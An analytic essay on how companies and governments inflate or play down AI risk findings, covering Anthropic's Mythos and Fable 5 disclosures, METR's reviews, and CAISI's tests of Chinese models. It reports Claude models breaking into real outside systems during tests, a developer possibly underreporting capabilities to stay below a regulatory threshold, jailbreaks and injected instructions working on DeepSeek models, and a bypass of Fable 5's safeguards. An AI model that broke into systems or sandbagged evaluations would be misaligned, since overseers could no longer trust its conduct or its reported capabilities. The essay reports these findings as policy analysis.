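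Under Floyd's criteria, emergency action is permissible only if it is more likely to succeed than less harmful alternatives. A government that neglects ordinary regulation will therefore find its emergency orders easier to defend, because the legislature hasn't created any alternatives. That is a reason to ask whether officials had earlier chances to make an order unnecessary whenever they plead necessity.

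### Threats to one nation and threats to humanity

Domestic regulation can't deal with a danger that spreads through other countries' models, and emergency measures taken for one nation's security may make cooperation with those countries harder. Nathan Sears's dissertation supports this worry with a study of ten attempts at macrosecuritization, which means getting a danger treated as a threat to all humanity. The cases include the control of atomic energy, nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, the ozone hole, global warming and AI. Sears found that these attempts tend to fail when the great powers treat the danger mainly as a matter of their own national security, and that governments' responses then often make the danger worse.

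Atomic energy is the classic case. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control it but planned to keep its own bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union, which was building its own bomb, refused. Each government had reason to think the other's terms would leave it exposed, and an arms race followed.

Countries can agree to ban a weapon even when they treat it as a national-security matter, as they did with biological weapons. President Nixon renounced them in 1969, and three years later the United States, the Soviet Union and many other states signed a treaty banning them. National security was part of the reason. American officials saw little military use for germs in a country that already had nuclear weapons, and they didn't want weaker states to acquire a cheap means of mass killing. But the treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly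 expanded its program after signing.

Ten cases can't establish a general rule, especially when several of them concern nuclear weapons and involve the same two rivals. It is also hard to tell whether talk of national security leads governments to refuse cooperation or whether intense rivalry causes both. If rivalry causes both, changing the language would achieve little. The contrast between atomic and biological weapons fits this explanation, because the great powers wanted atomic weapons for themselves and thought they could do without biological ones.

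If that is right, the prospects for cooperation on AI depend on the capability. No major power gains from a model that helps strangers make a pathogen, so governments have a common interest in testing for that ability and restricting it. But intelligence services want offensive cyber capability for their own use, so a national framing is likely to do more harm there. The June order made no exception even for the British government's testers, who had helped check Fable 5's safeguards.

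## Do AI companies gain by inflating findings or by playing them down?

Officials who decide whether to act on a finding get much of their evidence from the model's developer, which could gain or lose money from their decision. Critics accuse AI companies both of exaggerating dangers to look impressive and of hiding them to keep selling. A company can do both at once, because the most valuable reputation in this market is for building the most powerful model and keeping it under control. A developer therefore has reason to exaggerate what its model can do and play down any failure of its safeguards.

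### How the incentives change

An alarming finding can attract investors, because it suggests that the company is close to building something valuable. A model that can break into computers, for example, is probably also good at programming. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, seven months after it announced Mythos Preview. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the sale raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, making it the largest initial public offering ever. That doesn't show that the warnings raised the price, because the company's revenue was also growing very fast.

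The same finding can delay sales, bring in the government and create legal liability. A company selling shares has to describe its risks to investors. Before Anthropic's share offering, The State of AI, a commentary site, argued that the company would be at legal risk whatever it wrote. Describing the danger as its own researchers do would give opposing lawyers a signed admission, while saying less would produce a filing that contradicted the public statements of a serving head of research.

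The balance between these incentives depends on what the company has to lose at the time, as Anthropic's statements between April and June illustrate.

| Stage in 2026 | Reasons to sound the alarm | Reasons to reassure | What Anthropic said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, April | Attention, and no public sales to lose yet | Officials might restrict the model before it earns much | Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release |
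| Release, June 9 | A dangerous underlying model makes good safeguards look valuable | Customers and officials must believe that the product is safe | Safeguards made Fable 5 fit for general sale |
| Enforcement, June 12 | Almost none | An order would stop sales at once | Amazon's bypass was narrow and revealed little |

These statements are compatible, but each also suited the company at the time. An honest company and an opportunistic one could have made the same statements in the same order, so we can't tell from the shift alone which Anthropic was. Anthropic's behavior in June fits the opportunistic reading less well. With its share offering approaching, it also called for slower development of new models until better safeguards existed, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic (Sorta) Calls for Pause on AI Development*. It cited internal data suggesting that AI systems were close to improving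 themselves without human help.

The June order may have changed incentives for the whole industry. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites an administration official who said that any future model more capable than Mythos would have to go through the government before release. A developer that believes this has a reason to report results just below Mythos's level. It could do so without lying if it didn't try very hard to draw out what its model can do.

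### When talk is cheap

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and the listener can't verify it. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much such a message can convey when the speaker and the listener want somewhat different things.

Suppose a model's danger lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the company knows the value. The official wants a response that matches the danger, but the company benefits from alarm and wants one 0.1 higher. If the official took reports at face value, the company would add 0.1 to each one. Once the official learned to subtract 0.1, the company would add more, and soon the official could learn nothing from exact figures.

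A cruder message can still be believed. In this example, the company can credibly report whether the danger is above or below 0.3. The official then chooses the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "below" and 0.65 for "above". A company whose model is at exactly 0.3 would like a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by lying. Companies with safer models prefer the lower response, and those with more dangerous models prefer the higher one. If the company wanted a response 0.25 or more above the true danger, the official could learn nothing from its report.

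The message "below 0.3" is fairly precise, while "above 0.3" covers everything from mild concern to catastrophe. A company that gains from alarm therefore tells officials more when it reassures them than when it warns them. If the company instead wants a response 0.1 too low, the cut-off moves to 0.7 and its warnings become the more precise message. By this reasoning, if Anthropic gained from alarm in April, its word alone that Mythos was dangerous should have changed officials' views only a little. If it gained from reassurance in June, the same applies to its word that the bypass was minor.

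Crawford and Sobel assume that the listener knows which way the speaker is biased and by how much, but officials dealing with an AI company often don't know this. Crawford and Sobel also assume that nobody can check the message, whereas outsiders eventually tested many of the Mythos claims. A developer that expects a check has less to gain from exaggerating, particularly if it will need the same officials to believe it again.

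### What inflation does to a true warning

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, can be used to calculate how much a reputation for exaggeration reduces the credibility of a company's warnings. Suppose that 20 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and that a company issues warnings about 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. For every 100 models, it then issues 18 true warnings and 8 false ones, so about 69% of its warnings are true.

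Now suppose the company calls half of its safe models dangerous. It issues 40 false warnings alongside the same 18 true ones, so only about 31% of its warnings are true. The table also includes a third company, which rarely issues warnings.

| The company's habit | Dangerous models it warns about | Safe models it warns about | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance of danger after reassurance |
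|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 10% | 69% | 3% |
| Inflates | 90% | 50% | 31% | 5% |
| Plays down | 40% | 2% | 83% | 13% |

An official who acts only when danger is more likely than not would act on the careful company's warning but ignore the inflating company's, even when that company's model is dangerous. If officials can't tell which companies inflate, they will discount warnings from all of them, so an exaggerating company bears only part of the credibility loss it causes. The company that plays dangers down is highly credible when it issues one of its rare warnings, but it gives no warning about 12 of every 20 dangerous models.

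Independent testing can restore much of the credibility that findings lose when companies inflate them. If an outside evaluator with the careful company's error rates also finds the model dangerous, the chance that it is dangerous rises from 31% to about 80%. This assumes that the evaluator's mistakes are independent of the company's. A reviewer who works mainly from the company's report will repeat some of its errors, so the reviewer's agreement is weaker evidence.

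### Acts that cost something

A company can make itself more believable by doing something expensive. Michael Spence, who developed the theory of signaling in the 1970s, showed that this works only if the act is worthwhile for those who are telling the truth and not for those who are pretending.

Suppose withholding a model costs a company 10 in lost sales and earns it 6 in reputation. The developer of a safe model would lose 4 by withholding it, so it releases the model. The developer of a dangerous model would also avoid 8 in expected lawsuits and penalties, so it gains 4 by withholding. Observers can then infer from each company's decision which kind of model it has. But if the reputation is worth 12, perhaps because the company is about to sell shares, both developers gain by withholding, and observers can no longer tell the models apart by that decision.

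OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 is the usual example. In February 2019 the company announced a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but said it would publish only a small version because it feared people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. Critics had from the start accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, and in August two recent Brown University graduates released their own replica. OpenAI replied that it was experimenting with responsible publication before more powerful models arrived.

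The critics were broadly right about GPT-2's dangers, though that doesn't show OpenAI was insincere. The delay was weak evidence of sincerity because OpenAI had no product to sell in early 2019 and so gave up little revenue. But it did have investors to impress. It created a for-profit arm the month after the announcement, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July.

Withholding Mythos Preview probably cost Anthropic far more, since it already had paying customers who would have wanted the model. But partners were using it, the announcement brought Anthropic a great deal of attention, and sceptics suspected that the model wasn't ready for general sale. There is no public figure for the lost revenue, so the strength of this signal is hard to judge.

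Slowing training can hurt a company even more, because rivals may catch up in the meantime. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, after a series of incidents with misbehaving models. Outsiders can't see how much training each company would otherwise have done. If both slow down, neither loses much ground to the other. Cotra complains more broadly that companies don't make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute.

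Restrictive filters are easier to observe, since customers notice when the company blocks harmless requests. But Anthropic had to tighten Fable 5's cyber filter to get the product back on sale, so that change is weak evidence of what the company believes. Its strict biology filters are better evidence, because it adopted them without a comparable order.

In October, Dario Amodei listed biology filters among several costly choices Anthropic had made. He was replying to Nathan Calvin, a critic who had compiled nine counterexamples from the company's conduct. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange. Amodei also cited the delay of Mythos, the refusal to sell to companies based in China, a dispute with the Pentagon over terms of use, and a gift of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund. Calvin's list included deals for $500 billion of computing power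 and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research.

Amodei answered that the spending was ordinary business, that some other items on the list "could have been handled better", and that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry only if it stays at the frontier. This last argument makes the company's acts much harder to interpret, because if safety requires Anthropic to lead, almost anything that helps it compete can also count as a safety measure. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes the company, accepts that the acts on Amodei's list came at substantial cost, but thinks other considerations compelled Anthropic to act in several cases.

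### The regulatory-capture charge

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Nolan reports that David Sacks has repeatedly accused Anthropic of attempting this by spreading fear about AI. Testing and reporting rules cost a large developer a small share of its revenue but may ruin a start-up, so the suspicion is that a large developer can protect itself from competition by frightening legislators into passing them.

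Anthropic's support for SB 53, a 2025 California law, is poor evidence for this charge. The law makes developers of the most powerful models publish safety policies and report serious incidents, and it reserves its heaviest duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million. It therefore burdens Anthropic and its largest rivals but few small ones. Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version than passed, when AI regulation was unpopular and politically risky to support.

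Export controls fit the charge better, because Anthropic supports them and they hold back Chinese developers that compete with it. They might also serve Anthropic's stated cause by reducing the danger from models with weaker safeguards.

The most awkward evidence is a draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with Congress and that leaked in the autumn. According to Mowshowitz, it would have overridden significant parts of state AI law and appeared to make it very hard for the executive branch to block a company's models. In June, Tom's Hardware had described Anthropic as an opponent of federal attempts to override state regulation. If Anthropic changed its position, it did so after the government had forced its best-selling kind of product offline for more than two weeks. The bill looks more like an attempt to protect the company from officials than to burden small rivals. Some of that protection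 may be good policy, given how the June order came about. Amodei conceded that the draft bill, among other things, could have been handled better.

The economist Bruce Yandle described the general pattern in 1983 as "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday liquor sales out of conviction, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell more on Sundays. The bootleggers' profits had no bearing on whether drinking was harmful. Legislators evaluating an AI rule need to know who pays for it and how much risk it removes, and they can find out both without deciding whether Amodei is motivated by conviction or profit.

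### Has Anthropic played its own risks down?

The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models. In August Anthropic published a long report on the risks of its own models. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of the danger of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its misuse filters that it had previously missed.

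In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

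This supports a limited version of the charge. Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but its argument was weaker than it looked from outside, and some of what it withheld would have made readers less confident. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could have missed problems that weren't in it. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, so it probably wasn't trying to hide criticism.

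METR had much more access for its next assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Most of the team thought that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

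*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under 2 and thought the true figure was more likely lower than higher, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". The public wording matched Anthropic's best guess but left out how close to 2 that guess was and how uncertain.

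Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. The safety reason for the redactions is plausible, but they also suit Anthropic commercially, and readers who can't see the evidence can't tell which consideration explains them.

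Anthropic has also published findings that embarrassed it. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but the test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic found three incidents by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. It found the fourth while preparing material for METR, and then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

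Anthropic went looking for more incidents, which a company that wanted only to reassure people would not have done. The incidents also reflected badly on its testing, so they made poor advertising. But Anthropic had earlier written to Congress that the misconfiguration best explained such incidents and that they were not "evidence of misaligned goals". Mowshowitz says it later walked that letter back. Anthropic disclosed the events fully but offered the interpretation that suited it best. Outsiders who check only whether a company has reported an incident will miss it when the company plays the incident down in this way.

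### The November statement

The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organized *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accused it of racing to be first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its safety image to court investors, employees and the public. More than 1,000 people signed within a week. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) lists the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker among the signatories, along with AI safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible.

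The Center accused Anthropic of presenting self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, lobbying to weaken AI safety bills, and, in February, dropping its unilateral commitments to pause. The last charge is the easiest to verify. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had set out when the company would stop or slow development. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute described the original pledge as a promise to stop building if capabilities outran the ability to control them. In the October exchange, Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

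Amodei's reply to Calvin, which came before the statement, is also the fullest public answer to the other charges. In September a company spokesperson had answered a departing researcher's accusation of "gambling with our lives" by citing the company's tests for dangerous capabilities and "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" (City AM, *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*).

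Sacks and the Center for AI Safety criticize Anthropic for opposite reasons. Sacks thinks the company exaggerates the danger. The Center thinks the danger is real and that the company is adding to it, so its complaint depends on Anthropic's warnings being at least roughly true. They can't both be right about the same danger, though both could be wrong. The change to the pause commitments is real regardless of who signed, and the number and fame of the signatories add little, because a Fields Medal in mathematics doesn't help anyone judge a company's filters or its lobbying. Some signatories also have competing interests. Thomas Wolf's company, Hugging Face, distributes models that compete with Anthropic's, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded the rival developer xAI.

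### Findings from rivals and partners

Competitors have the expertise to test each other's models and a reason to look hard for faults, but they also have a reason to exaggerate what they find. Amazon's position in June was more complicated because it invested in Anthropic, supplied it with computing power and competed with it by developing its own AI models.

As an investor, Amazon stood to lose if the government took Fable 5 off the market, which makes its report more credible. As a competitor, it might have gained. As a cloud company that sells to governments, it had reason to help officials who called and to avoid blame if an attacker later misused a model running on its servers. Nobody outside Amazon knows which of these interests mattered most, or whether any did. Nolan reports that it was unclear whether Amazon had tested Fable 5 at the White House's request or on its own initiative.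 Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss the details.

Because the motives conflicted, officials could learn little about the finding from its source and much more from the prompts, code and results. In 1986 the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied cases where interested parties can withhold evidence but can't fake it. They showed that even a fairly unsophisticated decision-maker can reach the right answer if parties with opposing interests have the same evidence and are free to present it, because each will reveal what the other would like to hide.

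The June dispute met these conditions only in part. Anthropic had seen what it believed was the relevant report and had an obvious reason to expose its weaknesses, but it had little time to do so before the order. The same logic applies to AISLE and Vidoc, which tried to reproduce the Mythos findings. Both sell competing tools and had a reason to make Mythos look ordinary, but they published enough of their methods for Semgrep and others to find the limits of their results. If others can reproduce a biased source's test, it can be more useful than a secret test from a neutral source.

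### What a motive can show

Several Anthropic and OpenAI researchers have said that they sincerely fear the technology they are building. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. A colleague, Samuel Marks, wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried. This is evidence against the theory that the warnings are a marketing plan, though employees who own stock have a financial interest. It is much weaker evidence that Hubinger's estimate is right, because people can be sincere and mistaken, and those who join such a company may already have been more worried than average.

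A company's motive affects how much to believe a claim that nobody has checked. As the table of warnings shows, a claim is weaker evidence if the company would likely have made it even if it were false. Anthropic would probably have called Amazon's bypass minor in June whether or not it was, so the statement was almost no evidence that the bypass was minor. Its report of four break-ins by its own models is stronger evidence, because it would have been much less likely to report them if they hadn't happened.

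Once someone has tested a claim, the speaker's motive matters much less. OpenAI announced in 2019 that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, and Anthropic said the same of Mythos Preview in 2026. Motive alone could not distinguish the two announcements, because both companies stood to gain from the attention. Amodei was even involved in both, as an author of the GPT-2 paper and as the head of Anthropic. The fears about GPT-2 turned out to be largely unfounded, but independent testers confirmed that Mythos Preview could carry out attacks that no earlier model had completed.

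## Do governments gain by inflating findings or by disputing them?

Governments also have interests in test results, and unlike companies they can issue orders based on a result or stop an agency from publishing it. Evidence of a serious threat can help justify larger budgets, new powers, pressure on a company that officials dislike, or action against a rival state. Doubt about the threat can protect an industry, a program of deregulation or the military's access to a useful tool. A government may have reasons to emphasize a threat and to play it down at the same time. On June 30, 2026, the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the same day CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced AI models to nuclear weapons (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

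### Who wants what

The offices that handle findings about AI want different things. The table lists their likely motives, which aren't evidence of what any office did.

| Office | Possible gains from a serious threat | Possible gains from doubt or silence |
|---|---|---|
| White House | Control over agencies and companies, credit for acting | Keeping its promise not to burden the industry |
| Pentagon and intelligence agencies | Budgets, authority over testing | Free use of the models, secrecy about flaws they could exploit |
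| Commerce Department | A larger role for export controls and for CAISI | Foreign sales for American companies |
| Legislators | Hearings, new laws, a case against the other party | Support from the industry |

Some of these interests conflicted over CAISI. In June, officials told it to pause its public reports on AI models while the administration carried out the president's new executive order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The *Journal* called the executive order a win for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and for Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who was among the officials who told CAISI to pause. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

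By October the center had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the White House planned to take control of three of the center's senior officials. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. But a senior Commerce official said that six months earlier Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the center, so the department may not have opposed the move. Critics quoted in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the industry, though nobody has shown that an official changed one. Others hope that closeness to the president will bring the center more than its current $10 million a year, which is about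 an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

Legislators from both parties wanted CAISI to publish more, partly because its findings embarrassed China. In June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let the center publish and praised its work on security flaws in Chinese models (Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*). In August, Khanna (2026), a House Democrat, complained that the center no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in those models.

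### Threat inflation

Political scientists studied threat inflation long before AI. A 2009 volume edited by Trevor Thrall and Jane Cramer defines it as an attempt by elites to create more concern than a disinterested analysis would justify. That definition is hard to apply when every analyst has an interest. In a 2004 article on how the Bush administration sold the Iraq war, Chaim Kaufmann offered signs that an outsider can look for. Officials make claims that no disinterested expert would find plausible, assume the worst on many unrelated questions, and hold alarming evidence to a lower standard than reassuring evidence. They also argue in circles, for example by treating Saddam Hussein's hostility as proof that he had weapons and the weapons as proof of his hostility.

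Honest mistakes on unrelated questions should go in both directions, so a long run of mistakes in the same direction suggests bias. Kaufmann asked why public debate hadn't corrected the claims, and put much of the blame on the president's control of intelligence and authority in foreign policy. AI differs in that a developer usually knows more about its model than officials do, whereas in 2002 almost nobody outside the government had equally good information with which to contradict it.

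Joshua Rovner's *Fixing the Facts* (2011) argues that leaders are most likely to interfere with intelligence when they have publicly committed themselves to a disputed policy and important groups at home oppose it. While the argument stays private, leaders who dislike an assessment can often ignore it. In public, intelligence helps them persuade doubters, because people assume that the agencies know secrets. But once leaders have cited the agencies, any disagreement from the agencies would embarrass them, so they press the agencies to agree. They may change the wording of an assessment, or appoint pliable managers and let analysts know which answer is welcome.

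Outsiders can test Rovner's account. If he is right, an agency's judgments should harden after a leader publicly commits to a policy, and most of all when the policy faces serious opposition.

### The missile gap and the Iraq estimates

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Americans feared that it would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. US intelligence officially estimated in August 1958 that the Soviets could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. The Air Force, which stood to receive much of the money for a response, gave higher figures than the Army and Navy. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the "missile gap" in 1960. President Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, partly because of secret photographs from U-2 spy planes that he couldn't reveal.

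In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, the agencies cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The true number was probably about four. No public inquiry followed, but a Pentagon memorandum written for the Kennedy White House in 1963 concluded that the old estimates had been reasonable though wrong. That conclusion suited Kennedy, but it is plausible because the analysts didn't know what Soviet factories were building and had to estimate from their capacity.

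Rovner's mechanism doesn't explain the original error, because the president in charge of the agencies wanted the threat to be smaller. The exaggeration came mostly from a military service and the opposition party. The mechanism does help explain what happened in February 1961, when Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no gap and the White House disowned the remark.

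The Iraq case fits Rovner's argument better. In August 2002 Vice President Dick Cheney said there was "no doubt" that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. In October the intelligence agencies issued an estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program, though the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear claim. After the invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991.

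Official inquiries into the intelligence on Iraq's weapons blamed the analysis more than political pressure. In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the underlying reports didn't support most of the main judgments, but found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts to change them. A presidential commission agreed in 2005, though it added that analysts had worked in an environment that did not encourage skepticism. In Britain, Lord Butler's 2004 review found no deliberate distortion but criticized the government's public dossier for leaving out warnings about how thin the intelligence was.

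Rovner thinks the American inquiries defined pressure too narrowly, and points out that the agencies' judgments became firmer after leaders had committed themselves. Robert Jervis, another scholar of intelligence, replied that analysts had believed for years that Iraq had weapons, as had intelligence services in countries that opposed the war. Both can be right, since pressure may have removed analysts' doubts about something they already believed. Political influence therefore remains possible even when an inquiry finds that nobody ordered analysts to change a conclusion.

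### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models are a good test of Rovner's prediction, because a cabinet secretary made a public commitment about them at the start. On September 30, 2025, CAISI published its first evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced the results with a statement from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Lutnick would have been embarrassed if later tests had shown Chinese models to be equal or safer.

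CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, as described in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The table shows the main results of this and later evaluations.

| Models and date of publication | Capability | Safeguards or cost |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks | With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of malicious requests and American models 8% |
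| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | About eight months behind the American frontier | Cheaper than the closest American model on 5 of 7 tests |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Similar to American models released four to six months earlier | Blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models, but seemed harder to jailbreak than other Chinese ones |
| Kimi K3, July 2026, with UK AISI | Averaged 17 of 32 steps in "The Last Ones", compared with 28.5 for the best American models | Safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks |

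The later findings were mixed rather than harsher, and political pressure would have produced simpler ones. The center reported that DeepSeek V4 was good value, and NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable downloadable model at its release. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack once in ten attempts but never achieved full control in 41 exploit-building tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average.

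Critics suspected that CAISI chose tests on which Chinese models do badly. By DeepSeek's own data, V4 was about as good as American models released two months earlier, whereas CAISI had put the gap at eight months. CAISI replied in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) that it had committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, used DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced one of the company's published scores.

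This is a good answer to the charge of picking tests after seeing the results, but the estimate still depends on which skills the tests cover. V4 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on four of the five science and mathematics tests. It trailed in software engineering and cybersecurity, where CAISI estimated its score from a subset of the tasks. CAISI weighted five fields equally, and a different weighting would have produced a different lag. CAISI also relied partly on private tests, which developers can't train their models to pass but outsiders can't check.

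Independent figures suggest that any bias in the estimate was small. According to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, DeepSeek conceded a lag of three to six months in its technical paper, and other estimates put the American lead at about seven months. By that account, DeepSeek made more modest claims in the paper's text than CAISI's summary of DeepSeek's data suggests.

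The security findings need more careful reading. In 2025 CAISI found that agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools) built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their work, which matters to a company choosing a model. The jailbreak comparison matters less for deliberate misuse, because anyone who runs a downloaded model can get around its safeguards, as NIST acknowledged in the GLM-5.2 assessment. CAISI also reported that DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did, though the underlying rates were lower than this might suggest. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives rates of 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for V3.1, against 2 to 3% for American models.

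Some readers took the 2025 report to mean that DeepSeek had hidden spying tools in its models. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, the AI developer Eric Hartford objected that the report contained "zero evidence" of backdoors or malicious code. He is right, but CAISI's main findings did not claim there were any. The exaggeration came from Lutnick's statement and from online readings of the report, which shows that others can misrepresent an agency's results even when its measurements are honest.

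Officials can also influence the public by choosing which results to publish. CAISI still published some results after June, releasing assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July. But the models named in NIST's list of the center's work since its 2025 renaming are Chinese, with American models serving as comparisons. Under President Biden, the center had published pre-release tests of American models. President Trump's AI Action Plan told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, so the pattern needn't reflect a wish to hide American faults. Even so, the public has learned more from the center about weaknesses in Chinese safeguards than in American ones.

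Anti-Chinese bias alone would not explain what Khanna complained about. In late 2025, according to NIST, CAISI had reported that another model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English. An administration that only wanted to discredit Chinese AI would have kept publishing such findings.

### The supply-chain-risk designation

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 started over contract terms, not a dangerous-capability evaluation. Anthropic's terms barred customers from using Claude for autonomous lethal warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told the department to require "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. He met Dario Amodei on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which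 draws on a later court opinion. Anthropic refused on February 26.

President Trump and Hegseth then accused Anthropic of endangering national security and declared it a supply chain risk. Hegseth made the designation formal on March 3, and three days later his department ordered its offices to remove the company's products within 180 days.

Hegseth had relied on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March. She wrote that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", and called the measures "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", meaning punishment for protected speech. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called the decision "a disgrace" and said it contained dozens of factual errors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing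 Trump Ban on AI Tool*. On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The government said it would appeal, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*.

On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from performing national-security functions (Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

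The judges disagreed mainly about whether a supply chain risk requires bad intent. The law refers to sabotage, malicious functions and other manipulation. The majority held that "manipulate" can mean to control something skillfully, so the company's motive didn't matter. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant hostile, deceptive acts. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that ordinary license terms could now make any contractor a supply chain risk. CCIA is a technology trade association whose members have an interest in the outcome.

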